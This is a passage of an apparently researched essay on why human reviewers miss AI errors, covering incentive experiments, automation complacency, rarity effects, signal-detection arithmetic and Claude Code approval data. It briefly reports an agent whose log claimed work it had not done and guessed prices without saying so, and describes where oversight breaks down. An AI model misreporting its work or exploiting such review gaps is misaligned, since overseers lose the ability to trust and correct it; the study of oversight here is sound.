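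In the table, pay and feedback raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on the puzzle without a chatbot and by 15 on puzzles where the chatbot gave wrong answers. So people may have rejected more wrong advice mainly because they were solving puzzles better in general, rather than because they had started to check the chatbot. Even with pay and feedback, their accuracy was 19 points lower when the chatbot gave wrong answers than when they had no chatbot.

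The difference between pay and feedback matters in practice because employers can offer reviewers a bonus but usually can't tell them straight away whether each decision was right. An employer who already had that information wouldn't need reviewers. Pay does seem to have some effect by itself, since the people who did mazes for 50 cents got no feedback during the main set.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments that varied the money at stake, both with and without AI advice. With money at stake, people asked for advice less often, and in one of the experiments they also gave more correct answers when advice was available. Without advice, the stakes didn't affect how many answers were correct. This suggests that the money made people rely less on the AI rather than making them better at the questions. As in the maze study, the higher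 stakes raised V and had the predicted effect on accuracy. But the experimenters observed how often people asked for advice, and a person who asks less often isn't necessarily checking more.

### When a bonus for independent work backfires

An employer could pay people for doing the work themselves instead of rewarding right answers more. *When Thinking Pays Off* tested this with 180 people, divided equally among three payment schemes. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's label and confidence level. They could accept the label or press a button to classify the photograph themselves, which replaced the AI's label with a list of all 16 categories.

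In the paper's model, effort no longer biases people towards the AI's label if the bonus for solving correctly equals the effort cost divided by the person's chance of being right. If solving a photograph takes effort worth 1p and the person succeeds half the time, the bonus should be 2p. The experimenters couldn't observe effort costs, so they chose bonuses that kept the maximum earnings the same in all three groups.

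| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only when the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay for solving correctly | None | 3p | 6p |
| AI labels accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI tends to beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
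| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly changed people's choices. This fits the theory, since the bonuses more than offset the effort cost c. With a bonus on every photograph, someone with a 50% chance of being right earned 3p on average by solving, as much as they would have earned by accepting a label that was certain to be correct.

But the bonus on every photograph didn't lead to much extra thinking. A participant who agreed with the AI could press the button, pick the AI's label from the list and earn 6p instead of 3p. People in this group pressed the button and then gave the AI's answer 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% in the group without a bonus. Some of these matches must be honest, because a person who studies a photograph will often see what the AI saw. But several participants admitted that they chose to solve photographs they already agreed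 with the AI about, just to collect the bonus. The group's accuracy is also suspicious. On photographs that people usually find hard and the AI gets right, they accepted only 29.7% of the AI's labels but still gave the right answer 84.1% of the time.

The experimenters conclude that the bonus on every photograph made people less accurate and the targeted one made them more accurate. The evidence for both claims is weak, because the overall differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be well within chance for groups of 60. The paper reports them as highly significant, apparently because its weighting method treats the data as if they came from many more people. The seven-point gain on photographs where people tend to beat the AI is more promising, but still too small to be convincing with groups of this size. The fall in accepted labels is large enough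 to be convincing.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with the bonus on every photograph. An employer who wants the most right answers per hour might therefore prefer the bonus on every photograph, even though people gamed it, but these differences could also be due to chance.

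Unlike the maze and puzzle studies, this experiment recorded the decision to accept or solve. That is closer to observing a check, but the copying shows that people can click "solve" without checking anything, and they might also study a photograph carefully before accepting the label. A company that logs how often its reviewers open the source document would have the same problem if it paid them to open it. Paying them to catch seeded errors removes the incentive to copy, because a reviewer who copies the AI's answer earns nothing.

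### Making the error visible

The most effective change in any of these experiments was showing people where the AI had gone wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried two more ways of displaying the route through a hard maze. One line stopped at a wall it couldn't legally cross, and the other continued past the wall in blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion. The 16 people whose line stopped at the wall accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people shown no route or a written one, but they did not clearly differ from people who saw the ordinary line.

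Turning the line blue raises d almost to one and lowers c almost to zero, so the result matches the threshold's prediction. The study was small and exploratory, but its result counts against the idea that some people will accept an AI's answer whatever they see. However, software that can turn the line blue has already detected the AI's error and could reject the answer itself, so reviewers are most useful for errors that no software has marked.

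Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied errors of this kind in the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent logs its plans, actions and reasoning, with screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants set the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed.

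Errors like these are easy to miss because the log looks much the same whether the agent found a price or guessed it. The log was also sometimes wrong. One participant read that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

The researchers watched people work and asked them to think aloud, so they could see some lapses directly. Three participants had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to investigate. One of them noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and trusted it anyway. A low estimate of p can't easily explain this, because the participant had just seen a reason to suspect an error. A high effort cost could explain it, and so could a low stake, since nobody was going to buy the tickets.

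Other participants found the logs long and repetitive, so the next study tested three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They spent longest on the checklist, about nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the linked text. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so most of these differences may come from the tasks rather than the design of the summaries.

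When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows that the agent visited a sensible page but not that it misread the price there. In such cases, participants checked the agent's plan but not how well the agent had carried it out.

### A faster display that caught no more errors

In the final study, the checklist appeared next to the full log, and each requirement and assumption linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

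| | Ordinary log | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report accuracy percentages rather than the number of errors people caught, but their averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 with each display. The redesign saved time but didn't help people catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly, entirely because people rejected fewer correct answers.

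The display with the checklist also left people more confident about the errors they missed, though the size of this effect is very uncertain because people missed only 11 errors with each display. The effect could arise because the researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick, which could make the error look like a success. The blue line in the maze, by contrast, marked the error itself.

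Several participants checked the easiest parts, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. The display reduced c without raising d. According to the model of how long a check should last, people should look further and catch more errors when checking takes less effort, but that didn't happen here.

This is a weak test of the prediction, however, because the researchers asked participants to judge every answer, so they weren't free to skip the check. Participants spent almost four minutes on each answer, and most of the remaining errors seem to have got past people who were looking for them. Some participants said they wouldn't go to this much trouble in everyday life, where people might do a short check instead of none with a quicker display. Greater confidence could have the opposite effect, because people who miss an error and become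 more confident that the agent was right will probably expect fewer errors next time and have less reason to look.

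## Experiments on the AI's past accuracy and the rarity of its errors

The benefit of a check is proportional to p, the error rate the reviewer expects, so reviewers have less reason to check a more accurate AI. Psychologists tested versions of this idea on cockpit automation and airport X-ray screening long before chatbots existed.

### People watch reliable automation less

Automation complacency means failing to monitor an automated system closely enough. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of how it affects performance. People supervised automation that sometimes failed, and its reliability either stayed constant or varied over time. After about 20 minutes, people who also had other tasks were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant than when it varied. People whose only task was monitoring detected failures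 very efficiently in both conditions.

The need for a competing task fits Kurzban and colleagues' opportunity-cost account, since someone with nothing else to do gives up little by watching. AI reviewers usually do have a competing task, because they have other work open while approving an agent's actions.

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) review later eye-tracking studies in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. People who missed the automation's failures had looked at its part of the screen less than people who caught them. This is more direct evidence of reduced checking than a missed failure alone. Moving the automated task to the centre of the screen didn't solve the problem, so people can apparently have a display in front of them and still attend to something else.

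Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated adviser was reliable on either 65% or 90% of the missions. People with the better adviser made faster and more accurate decisions overall, but were more likely to accept its advice when it was wrong. Some participants saw how the adviser had calculated its scores. They rejected less of the 65% adviser's good advice, but were no better at catching the 90% adviser's mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with the better adviser were verifying less, which would explain why seeing the calculations didn't help them catch its mistakes.

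### How much checking is enough

The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to much of this research. They argued that a sensible person should look at a system less often if it rarely fails, and will then miss some failures. Suppose someone is watching several gauges, and the best schedule is to glance at the most reliable one once a minute. If a fault on that gauge shows for only 20 seconds, this person will miss it two times out of three even when following the schedule perfectly.

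A missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Merritt and colleagues note that it is circular to infer complacency from the failures it is supposed to explain, and that some researchers compare how often people look with how often they ideally should. The 1993 experiment compared two groups with each other rather than with an ideal, so its results could mean that people using automation with constant reliability watched too little, or that people using automation with variable reliability watched more than they needed to.

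The checking threshold is one benchmark for judging whether a reviewer checks too little, but it depends on whose losses we count. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, a travel clerk who checks nothing is complacent when we count the agency's losses, but not when we count the clerk's own. If the AI is wrong once in 10,000 bookings, the clerk is right to skip the check by either standard. Whoever sets the task has to decide how much checking it requires before anyone can call a skipped check a lapse.

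### People miss more of what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Radiologists had raised the concern first, but according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues were the first researchers in visual cognition to explore it. Their experiment, published in 2005, found that the miss rate rose steeply as targets became rare. WBUR (2011) reported an example from a talk by Wolfe, based on such experiments. If 20 bags containing guns and knives are mixed into a pile of 40, a typical searcher misses about four of them, compared with eight or nine in a pile of 1,000.

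The effect also occurs in professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, so that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. They missed 12% of the cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, compared with the 30% that were missed in the clinic. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a special reading session differs from ordinary work in other ways, including the radiologists' workload.

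People can be much worse at spotting very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer could therefore have a good overall record and still miss most of an AI's rarest mistakes.

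Higher stakes can partly offset the effect of rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But when reward and prevalence had opposite effects, the effect of prevalence was stronger.

One explanation for why people miss rare targets more often is that they stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that people searching for rare targets inspect less of the picture before answering that nothing is there, and that they never inspected many of the targets they miss. The model of how long a check should last predicts this, because a lower p makes each further second less valuable. But people can also look at a rare target and dismiss it. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*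 attributes the effect in moving displays to how much evidence people need before they respond to a target, rather than to when they stop searching.

### Missing more errors without looking any less

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from the amount of evidence they demand before acting. Suppose each booking gives the clerk an impression of how wrong it looks. On a scale where the impressions have a standard deviation of 1, correct bookings average 0 and wrong ones average d′. A larger d′ means that the clerk can distinguish them better. The clerk rejects a booking when the impression is above a cut-off x. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z, then:

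share of errors missed = Φ(x − d′)

share of correct bookings rejected (false alarms) = 1 − Φ(x)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off that leads to the fewest mistakes is

x = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln((1 − p)/p)

As p falls, the best cut-off rises. For a clerk with a d′ of 2, the results are:

| Share of bookings that are wrong | Best cut-off | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
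| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 38% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The clerk examines every booking equally well in all four rows. When errors are rare, most bookings that look a bit odd are fine, so a clerk who wants to be right as often as possible lets them through, including most of the real errors. A campaign to make the clerk look harder would not address the cause, because the clerk's attention has not lapsed.

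The best cut-off also depends on the stakes. If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off at a 10% error rate goes back to 1.0, and the clerk misses only 16% of errors. An employer who scores reviewers on the share of decisions they get right is telling them to treat missed errors and false alarms as equally bad.

False alarms help to distinguish a stricter cut-off from skipped checks, so the two can't be told apart in studies that report only misses. Suppose a clerk keeps the cut-off at 1.0 but accepts 45% of bookings unread. This clerk misses 54% of errors, like the careful clerk in the 10% row, but wrongly rejects 8.7% of the correct bookings instead of 1.8%. The d′ calculated from these figures is well below 2, whereas a stricter cut-off leaves d′ unchanged.

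### Labelling rare cancer cells

Raters who label data for AI training often look for rare events too. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied people who classified images of white blood cells as blasts (cancerous cells) or non-blasts. They first reanalysed two earlier experiments with 96 students. The experimenters told the students before each block what percentage of the cells would be blasts, and gave no feedback during the main part.

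As the percentage of blasts rose, the students missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms. This happened in both experiments, one using 25%, 50% and 75% blasts and the other 10%, 50% and 90%. The students missed 51.1% of the blasts at 10%, and they called more than half of the healthy cells blasts at 90%. Each image contained a single cell to classify, so the students had little to search, and early stopping is a less natural explanation than a change in cut-off.

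Taking a majority vote of seven students usually reduced both kinds of mistake, but it increased misses at 10% prevalence and false alarms at 90%. Voting makes a mistake more common when each person makes it more than half the time. If seven people independently miss 40% of blasts, their majority misses 29%, but if each misses 60%, their majority misses 71%. A company that responds to rare errors by adding reviewers and taking a majority vote could therefore miss more of them.

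The field experiment had 290 participants on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two-thirds of the images they saw were unlabelled, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third had known answers, which participants saw after responding and which determined the prizes. Epping and colleagues set the share of blasts among these feedback images to either 20% or 50%. Some participants answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

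When 50% of the feedback images were blasts, people missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms, although the unlabelled images were the same in both conditions. So reviewers' cut-offs depend partly on the errors they find out about. The balanced feedback also raised the overall share of blasts from 20% to 30% and made misses count for more in the prizes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of people's expectations.

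When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, the results for the unlabelled images were roughly as follows:

| Type of label | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, probability recalibrated | 58% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated | 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated and then the average recalibrated | 9% | 3% |

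Recalibration used the images with known answers to correct the probabilities people gave, and this correction made them miss more blasts. The original miss and false-alarm rates imply a d′ of about 1.5. At 20% prevalence, someone with that ability would miss nearly 60% of blasts if they maximized correct answers. The participants had been more willing than that to call an image a blast, and the correction removed this leniency.

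Correcting the average helped because the average still contained useful information. Among images that nine people gave an average probability between 29% and 43% of showing a blast, about three-quarters did show one. A 50% cut-off classified all of these as healthy, while the second correction moved many of them above 50%. This suggests that reviewers often have suspicions that yes-or-no answers don't record. AI models trained on the labels also missed the fewest blasts when they learned from the fully corrected set.

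### Physicians whose AI got worse

Unlike the students sorting blood cells, who knew how common blasts were, reviewers usually have to work out for themselves how often an AI is wrong, and its accuracy may change. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians notice such changes. Its 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it. In fact, they had set its answers to be correct for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten.

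The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The sounds hadn't become harder, because half of the physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer, and these unaided answers were about equally accurate in every block. From the second block onwards, physicians with the AI were more accurate than the AI alone but less accurate than physicians without it.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so.

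This is surprising because the physicians were often overruling the AI. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians' 58% accuracy means they rejected 58% of its recommendations. Someone who is right 75% of the time without help should disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about three sounds in ten, and with an always-wrong AI on seven or eight.

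However, a physician who disagrees with the AI has to decide which of them is wrong, and the procedure that Schlicker and colleagues describe didn't include telling people the right answers. If the physician is right 75% of the time and the AI really is right 96% of the time, the AI is wrong in only 11% of their disagreements, so it makes sense for physicians to doubt themselves at first. They seem to have kept doubting themselves, because their confidence in their own classifications fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale while their trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03. In terms of the threshold, a run of disagreements should raise p, but it can instead lower d, the reviewer's belief that their own check would find the error.

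In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues also mismatched the sound and its picture on the screen as an extra clue that something was wrong, which could have confused people as well as alerted them. A real system's accuracy would rarely fall from 90% to zero in 40 cases. A slower or smaller decline would presumably be even harder to notice, although physicians in a clinic would have other information about their patients.

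### An assistant that is wrong every time

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people mostly trusted the AI from the start. The researchers had expected people to start out cautious and relax as the AI proved accurate, which is what should happen if past accuracy leads people to stop checking. In the experiments, people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

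The table shows the share of students who switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation. The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, in which the fifth question was one they had been unsure about. The other rows come from an experiment with 420 students, in which the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. The table excludes about half of those 420 students, who received a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

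| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confidently right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confidently right | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned a good deal from four conversations. Without it, the AI's record made no significant difference to how they responded on the fifth question, even though in those conversations the AI had argued against two answers that they were confident about and had got right. People without feedback did say afterwards that the consistently wrong AI had been wrong more often than the consistently right one.

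These results are hard to attribute to effort alone. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so they could check an answer only by thinking and by questioning the AI, which could argue plausibly for either answer. They also may have trusted the AI so much already that a good record could add little. In a further experiment with 263 decision-makers, all of whom received feedback, people who disagreed with an AI adviser in the first conversation deferred to it 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. After the AI had given four right answers, they deferred to it 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. A long run of good outputs may therefore matter less for reviewers who expect few errors from the start.

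### The same wrong grade from an AI or a colleague

Reviewers' expectations can also depend on who they think did the work. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. The teachers also received a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. The suggested grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was right and the fair grade was 2. Half the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the grade, and the other half read that an AI had.

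In the harsh version, teachers' grades were on average 1.38 points away from the fair grade when the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 when it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the average was 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

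Past accuracy can't explain the effect, since the teachers saw only one grade and no track record. A general belief that AI makes fewer mistakes doesn't explain it either, because that belief should have made teachers less likely to correct the lenient grades as well. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers saw the harsh AI as more competent and so were less willing to correct it. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their grades, so the ratings may partly be justifications of those choices.

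The effort-cost model is less able to explain why both groups, on average, left much of the error in place. A teacher only had to count the right answers on a short list to find the fair grade, yet between 46% and 64% of the three-point error remained, whatever the label. The teachers had little at stake, since their only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity for completing the survey. Some may also have thought the work deserved a 6 or 7. Still, an existing grade seems to influence people even when checking it takes almost no effort, and this influence was several times larger than the effect of the AI label.

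### How quickly beliefs follow accuracy

In the travel-clerk model, the clerk learns by counting. Each booking has the same weight, so the hundredth changes the estimate much less than the tenth. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compared this kind of learning with several alternatives. They used data from 240 students who classified ships with an automated adviser. After each ship, the students found out whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In most versions of the task, the adviser's accuracy changed without warning, in one case from 90% to 30% and back.

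On average, the estimates moved toward the adviser's true accuracy but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The most recent result also strongly influenced them, which wouldn't happen if people gave every result equal weight. In every version, a counting model best described at most 9% of the students, excluding those for whom no model was clearly best.

The best model overall had two estimates that update at different speeds. Each follows the rule

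new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

where the result is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the slow estimate, α averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the version. In the fast one, it averaged between 0.11 and 0.44. People report the slow estimate unless the two are far apart, in which case they report the fast one.

What a reviewer does after seeing an error depends on how they learn the error rate. Suppose a clerk has just stopped checking because their estimate of the error rate has fallen to 3.0%, and a customer then phones about a wrong booking. If the clerk learns by counting, the estimate rises to 5.9%, and the clerk checks again until 31 more bookings in a row have seemed correct. If the clerk instead switches between two estimates, the one in use jumps to 44% and drops to about 4% after one correct booking, and the clerk stops checking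 after about 25 correct bookings. For the clerk with two estimates, I used the average values from the version in which the adviser's accuracy stayed at 75% (α of 0.01 and 0.44, with a switch when the estimates differ by more than 0.31).

Both clerks go back to checking, and both stop again within a few dozen bookings. The second clerk is much more alarmed at first, so a manager who watched only the next booking or two would overestimate how long the effect lasts. These figures are extrapolated from students whose adviser was often wrong and who reported beliefs rather than deciding whether to check. The students also differed considerably from one another. In the version with the smallest drop in accuracy, a model with no learning best described 47% of the students with a clear result.

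People who change their beliefs about an aid's reliability may not change how they check it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Merritt and others. That experiment found no evidence that people whose beliefs more closely tracked changes in an aid's reliability were better at catching its failures. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback while an automated aid's reliability rose or fell. Their performance rose and fell with its reliability, but their trust declined in both cases.

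When people find out promptly whether the AI was right, they therefore track its accuracy roughly as a learning model predicts, though they overreact to the latest result and are slow to accept a lasting change. Without that feedback, the physicians mostly failed to notice a collapse in the AI's accuracy, and the students in Jones and colleagues' study relied on a consistently wrong AI as much as on a consistently right one. Reviewers who have stopped checking usually get little such feedback.

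## Records of checking at work

The maze solvers, the physicians listening to heart sounds and the Greek teachers all knew they were taking part in research. Workplace records show what people do when checking is part of an ordinary day and mistakes have real consequences. They can show that people check less late in a shift, after many similar prompts or under a heavier load. But nobody measured how much effort a check would have taken the people who skipped it, and other things usually changed at the same time, so the records can't establish whether effort cost is the reason.

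### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows an approval prompt before many of these actions. In August 2026 Anthropic began moving most subscribers to a mode in which an automated classifier decides instead. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users had approved 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

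Anthropic argues that an approval rate this high suggests many users click without reviewing the command. But if 97% of the commands were fine, a user who read every command would also approve 97%. The rejected plans are more informative, because they show that Claude Code's users don't approve everything they see.

Even so, a plan differs from a prompt in every term of the checking threshold. Work can usually be done in several reasonable ways, so a plan is more likely to be one the user doesn't want. It is written in ordinary language, so it is easier to judge than a line of shell code. A bad plan can also waste an afternoon. The threshold therefore predicts more checking of plans, but we can't tell from the two percentages which of these differences matters. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having found a mistake.

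Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the rejection rate more than halved, from 7% to 3%. The drop could mean that users were reading less, or that the agent had improved and users were reading just as carefully.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive, such as one allowing any Python script, which can delete files or send them elsewhere just as a shell command can. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

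These standing permissions are the closest match in the records to the abrupt stop that some effort-cost models predict. A user who writes such a rule goes from some checking to none until they change the setting. Writing the rule is also a deliberate act, unlike a hurried click, although some users may not realise how much a rule about Python allows. The 97% figure leaves out every action these rules let through, so people looked at a smaller share of the agent's actions than the number of prompts suggests.

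### One dangerous command per tester

To find out how often people catch a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment, and partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

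The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The low overall rate is harder to explain away than the decline. With this many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Even the testers who met the dangerous command early missed it 83% of the time, so whatever happens to people over a long session accounts for only a small part of the failure.

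One reason could be that the testers had little to lose. The code wasn't theirs, and nobody would hold them responsible for a deleted database. V in the threshold was therefore probably close to zero, apart from any wish to do the job well. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, but they didn't know that the evaluation was about the prompts, so they may have concentrated on the code.

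Some testers may also have read the command and failed to see the danger. Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous, but doesn't report showing them to similar people and asking whether they were safe. Without that comparison, we can't distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who read it and missed the danger.

Another weakness of the decline from 17% to 5% is that each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late catches come from different people. Suppose a third of testers read the prompts and catch 41% of dangerous commands, while the others skim and catch 5%. Together they catch 17%. If the readers work slowly and never reach 50 prompts, only skimmers are left in the late group, and the rate falls to 5% without anyone becoming less careful. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the command or how many testers were in each group.

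If the decline did happen within people, tiredness is only one possible cause. A fully rational tester who isn't tired could also stop reading after seeing enough harmless prompts. A tester who first expects one bad command in ten, and updates as the travel clerk does, expects one in 60 after 50 harmless prompts. At the clerk's stakes and effort cost, that is well below the rate that makes checking worthwhile.

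Anthropic also published these results to justify a product change, so it has an interest in manual approval looking bad, and it designed the test, selected the dangerous commands and decided what to report. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study, though the true catch rate would have to be many times higher than 13.6% for manual approval to look safe.

People sometimes let harmful actions through even when their own work is at risk. Anthropic had an AI model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. This figure isn't a miss rate, because we don't know how many harmful actions users refused, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

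### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published six months before the product change, compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On that reading, experienced users still check the agent's work, but they do it where they think it is more useful.

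Interruptions are an uncertain measure of checking. Only 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users already had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Users who approve each step have less reason to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing a prompt. Experienced users may also take on harder work, which needs more correction.

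The comparison also involves different people. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the product from the start. Manual approval is also the default, so some of the change could come from users discovering that they can turn it off.

Checking less can be a sensible response to a better agent. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures give no evidence that intervening less made the staff's work worse.

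Anthropic had Claude estimate whether a person was involved in each action taken by agents that other companies had built on its models. It found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If people allocated checks purely by what was at stake, we might expect the reverse. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Checking every step therefore takes the most effort on the hardest tasks, which have the most steps.

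### How developers describe their own checking

Usage logs don't record what people were thinking. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning, and those who did only glanced at it. They put their effort into writing instructions, listing things the agent must never delete and working out a plan with it beforehand, and into reviewing what it had produced afterwards. Several said that careful planning saved them from having to find and fix mistakes later. This may be another reason Claude Code's users reject so many plans and so few commands.

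Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used in the final review:

- They treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and checked the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's explanations or a summary of the changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the work involved a tool or programming language they didn't know.

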